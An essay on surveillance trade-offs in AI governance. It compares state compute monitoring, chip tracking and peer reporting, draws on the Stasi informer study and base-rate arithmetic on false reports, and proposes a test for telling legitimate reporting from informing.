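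Political misuse is a more serious worry. A government could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's, or large companies could lobby for rules that only they can afford to follow. If people come to depend on AI for information and work, officials who decide which models may exist will have a great deal of power over them. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 show how quickly a government can act, whether or not its reasons are good.

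The danger is greatest if the monitoring system can also switch chips off. Baker and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a digitally signed permission. Whoever signs the permissions could cripple a company or, if the chips were abroad, another country's AI industry. A hacker who stole the signing key might be able to do the same.

Most mistaken accusations would be against companies. If inspectors' devices wrongly flagged 1% of the 140 or so very large data centres that existed in 2023, one or two owners would have to explain themselves, perhaps by rerunning part of a job under supervision. But a mistake about a rival country's data centre could lead to sanctions or an attack.

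A later government could delete a registry and unplug the power meters fairly easily. Removing a lock built into the chips would be much harder, and might require replacing the chips.

### Limits on state monitoring

The simplest guardrail is to exempt most computing from monitoring. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. In early 2024 they estimated that renting enough compute to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, though the rental price and chip speed they give imply about $500 million. Either amount is far more than an individual, a university laboratory or a typical start-up could spend.

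This protection could weaken as computing gets cheaper. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) notes that compute has looked like a "uniquely impersonal site for governance" partly because only a few large, well-known companies could afford enough of it to produce dangerous abilities. If small models become dangerous, a government will have to leave some of them without oversight or monitor many more people. A government that already had a monitoring system might be tempted to extend it.

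Another safeguard limits what inspectors learn. Nuclear inspectors have developed "information barriers", which confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement without revealing its design. An AI version might analyse a training run inside a sealed system and report to the regulator only whether the developer had followed the rule. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the answer could be a single bit, yes or no.

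A regulator that receives only yes-or-no answers can still estimate the size of a training run if it is allowed to ask repeatedly whether the run used more than a given number of operations, changing the number each time. If each question halves the range of possible answers, ten questions will narrow it to about a thousandth (1/2^10) of its original size. The law would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

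The monitoring devices themselves need limits because a power meter or network tap could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides agree on one simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder for them to leak secrets and for an attacker to sabotage many of them with one message.

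If a system can shut down chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent one government from shutting down a rival by itself, but it might also let one party block a justified shutdown. In a milder design, a developer's own designated chips would issue the licences while inspectors watched. The inspectors could see which chips were in use but could not turn them off.

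These technical limits need legal limits to support them. Sastry and colleagues recommend restricting the information regulators can request, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and giving companies access to the courts. They also recommend inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside an agency, and whistleblower protections for the regulator's staff.

A government might still not choose the most private design, because several of the technical methods are unfinished and officials in a hurry might settle for something more intrusive. The case for state oversight is strongest if the law sets these limits before an agency starts collecting information.

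### Counting chips and watching people

Some forms of oversight require little information about individuals. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would, for example, introduce checks on whether smugglers had moved exported AI chips to places such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this: inspecting buildings, asking companies to attest to the chips' location, or having the chips signal where they are.

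The semiconductor industry's trade association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

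A location signal shows the government which building a chip is in without revealing an engineer's opinion of the company, meetings or private messages. Verifying a ban on research is much more personal, because ideas leave few physical traces. The methods in Scher's catalogue include interviewing researchers, searching their homes and computers, and giving them lie detector tests. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, some of the methods could help governments repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

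Some methods that start with chips still intrude on people's privacy. Scher suggests that software could scan everything users type into AI systems and everything the systems produce, to find out whether people were using them for banned research. That would expose ordinary users' private conversations, which may be about an illness or a divorce. Counting chips therefore intrudes less than watching researchers does, but the same isn't true of all state oversight of compute.

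### What informers did to East Germany

The best-documented case of people reporting on their colleagues combined peer monitoring with a powerful state. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. The same share of a 5,000-person company would be 42 people. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and friendships, and met a Stasi officer in secret to report. The officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away.

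East Germans could lose a promotion, a job or a university place because of an informer's report, and the authorities often punished their relatives too. Many knew that informers were common, so they had reason to be careful even with friends.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated the lasting damage this did. Simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the government. In a fuller 2019 version of the study, the source of the figures below, Lichter and colleagues explain how they dealt with this problem.

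The researchers compared pairs of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of East Germany's district borders. The Stasi office in each district could largely decide how to watch its own area, but the central government made nearly all other policy. The number of informers could therefore change sharply at a border while the laws stayed the same.

A county might still have had more informers because its residents were unusual in some way. To remove such local causes, the researchers predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the predicted part of the difference between counties. They then looked at surveys of people who had lived in East Germany before reunification, assigning them to the county where they lived in 1989 even if they later moved.

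Counties that later had more informers did not differ significantly from the counties they were paired with in religion, voting or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. With only 102 observations, this check could have missed moderate differences, but it makes a causal reading more credible.

The effects of informing lasted long after the Stasi had gone. Roughly 14 more informers per 10,000 residents (one standard deviation) reduced trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008. The same increase reduced average income between 1991 and 2010 by €84 a month, or about 5%, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People also became less likely to say they would vote.

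The Stasi study is strong evidence that intense surveillance can do lasting harm, but weaker evidence about what would happen at an AI company. Places with more informers may also have had more arrests and other Stasi repression, and the study measures the combined effect. Surveillance at a company would also be easier to escape, since engineers can resign and East Germans could rarely leave the country. The case doesn't clearly favor either peer monitoring or state oversight, because the state directed the system but friends and colleagues did much of the watching.

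Distrust can outlast the surveillance system that caused it. Protesters occupied Stasi offices within weeks of the fall of the Berlin Wall, and since 1992 people have been able to ask to read their own files. Yet closing the organisation and opening its records did not restore trust quickly.

### Lateral surveillance

People can also watch each other without a secret police force asking them to. Andrejevic, in *The Work of Watching One Another*, calls it lateral surveillance when individuals, rather than agents of an institution, use surveillance tools to track one another. His examples, some of which appear in Hacking With Care's *On Lateral Surveillance (when hell is other people)* (2015), range from looking up a new acquaintance online to installing software that records what someone types.

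Andrejevic argues that peer monitoring does not replace surveillance from above. He says people copy the methods of police and marketers, learn to treat those around them as possible suspects, and take on the work of managing risks that an institution might otherwise have handled. He wrote mainly about partners, relatives and friends, and he interprets these habits but does not measure their effects.

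His argument is still relevant to proposals to have colleagues do the monitoring instead of the state. An AI company could tell its engineers that safety is everyone's job, then dismiss one of them for failing to notice a colleague's breach. The company would avoid paying for a proper safety team. Its engineers might start checking each other's messages and social media accounts to protect themselves, which could increase the total amount of monitoring even if the government did less.

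Making snooping visible can partly deter it. In Brin's restaurant example, diners rarely eavesdrop because everyone would see them leaning over. Similarly, if every engineer can read the experiment log and see who else has read it, anyone who snoops risks some embarrassment. An engineer who secretly searches a colleague's private accounts runs much less risk, and the colleague has no chance to explain what the engineer finds.

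### Why most reports could be false

Even a careful workforce could produce far more false reports than true ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 AI researchers are breaking a serious rule. Colleagues report half of the violators and, through mistakes or malice, 1% of the innocent. That gives 5 true reports and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so fewer than 5% of the reports are true.

The general formula is:

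share of reports that are true = v × d ÷ [v × d + (N − v) × f]

N is the number of researchers, v is the number of violators, d is the share of violators whom colleagues report, and f is the share of innocent researchers whom colleagues report. When violators are rare, false reports far outnumber true ones unless f is tiny. The table shows how different changes would help.

| Change | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
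|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Colleagues report every violator | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Colleagues report only 0.1% of innocent people | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Investigators act only if two colleagues independently report the same person | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |

The last row assumes that each researcher has two colleagues who might report them, each at the original rates. This arrangement misses three-quarters of the violators, although it looks attractive, and reports from two colleagues with the same grudge are not independent.

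The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a similar problem, in which 10 of 10,000 employees at US security agencies are spies. Even if lie detectors were more accurate than anyone should expect in practice, between 95% and 99.5% of the people who failed the test would be innocent. If the same test were given to a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty, because guilt is much more common in that group.

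A company can use this difference by starting with evidence of a breach instead of asking staff to look out for bad colleagues. If the experiment log shows missing reviews, and the 10 violators are among the 100 people who worked on those projects, investigators can ignore reports about everyone else. At the original rates, they would be left with 5 true reports and about one false one.

False reports also accumulate. If an innocent researcher has a 1% chance of being falsely reported each year, the chance of at least one false report over ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. A manager who kept every report could then find a complaint against some of the people they wanted to dismiss. Someone independent of management should therefore hold the reports and delete those that an investigation does not support.

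An investigation may harm even innocent people. The National Research Council warned that mass testing could hurt morale, end the careers of loyal staff and discourage good candidates from applying. AI companies could lose careful researchers in the same way, and those researchers may be the most likely to notice danger.

### What people stop writing down

A researcher who fears being misunderstood can avoid leaving evidence. An engineer who would once have noted a suspiciously good test result in the shared log might tell only a close friend, or nobody. The next person to check the log would then be less likely to notice the problem.

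In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units whose nurses had better relationships and more supportive managers recorded more medication errors. She suggested that these nurses were more willing to discuss their mistakes. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a team is safe because it records few errors.

American aviation encourages pilots to report honest mistakes by limiting the penalties for them. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own errors to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional breaches if the pilot files a report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI company could offer similar protection to an engineer who admits missing a review, while still punishing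 someone who deliberately hides a dangerous result.

State inspectors who read the same logs and messages could make people just as guarded. Counting chips largely avoids this problem, because a device that records only how much power a cluster uses gives engineers no reason to hide their doubts.

### When reporting becomes informing

Scher considers whistleblowing hard to misuse. This is reasonable for a programme that accepts only evidence of a banned project, but an authority could misuse the same channel by collecting gossip about people's loyalties. Any company that encourages its staff to report each other needs a way to distinguish such evidence from gossip.

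A workable test for distinguishing a reporting norm from an informer system is whether every report must meet two conditions: it describes something that a published rule forbids, and the accused person can respond before anyone penalises them. The norm has become an informer system once the people who receive reports can keep and use information about others that doesn't have to meet these conditions.

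An engineer's report of an unreviewed pathogen project is legitimate because the company has published its rule, the log records whether a review took place, and the reported colleague can produce an exemption if there is one. The Stasi's monitoring was abusive because its officers gathered information about people's opinions and could damage their careers without telling them why.

The criterion allows anonymous reports and rewards. Investigators can check an anonymous claim that a review is missing, but a person accused of seeming disloyal has nothing definite to answer, even if the accuser signs the statement. It also doesn't matter much whether the reports go to a government or a company. An employer that asks staff to name colleagues with a bad attitude is running an informer system even if no official sees the list.

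In 2002, the US government proposed Operation TIPS, a plan to have workers such as lorry drivers and utility staff report suspicious activity. They would have been reporting their impressions rather than breaches of a rule. Oregon Humanities' *You Are Being Watched* recounts that a bipartisan coalition removed the plan from the Homeland Security Act after the Republican House leader insisted that "Citizens will not become informants."

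This criterion is hardest to apply to dangerous but legal work, because the person reporting it has no rule to cite. An engineer should still be able to warn that a lawful project could help someone build a weapon. The company or regulator can treat the report as a warning about the project, which may lead to new tests or a new rule, and not as evidence against the people working on it.
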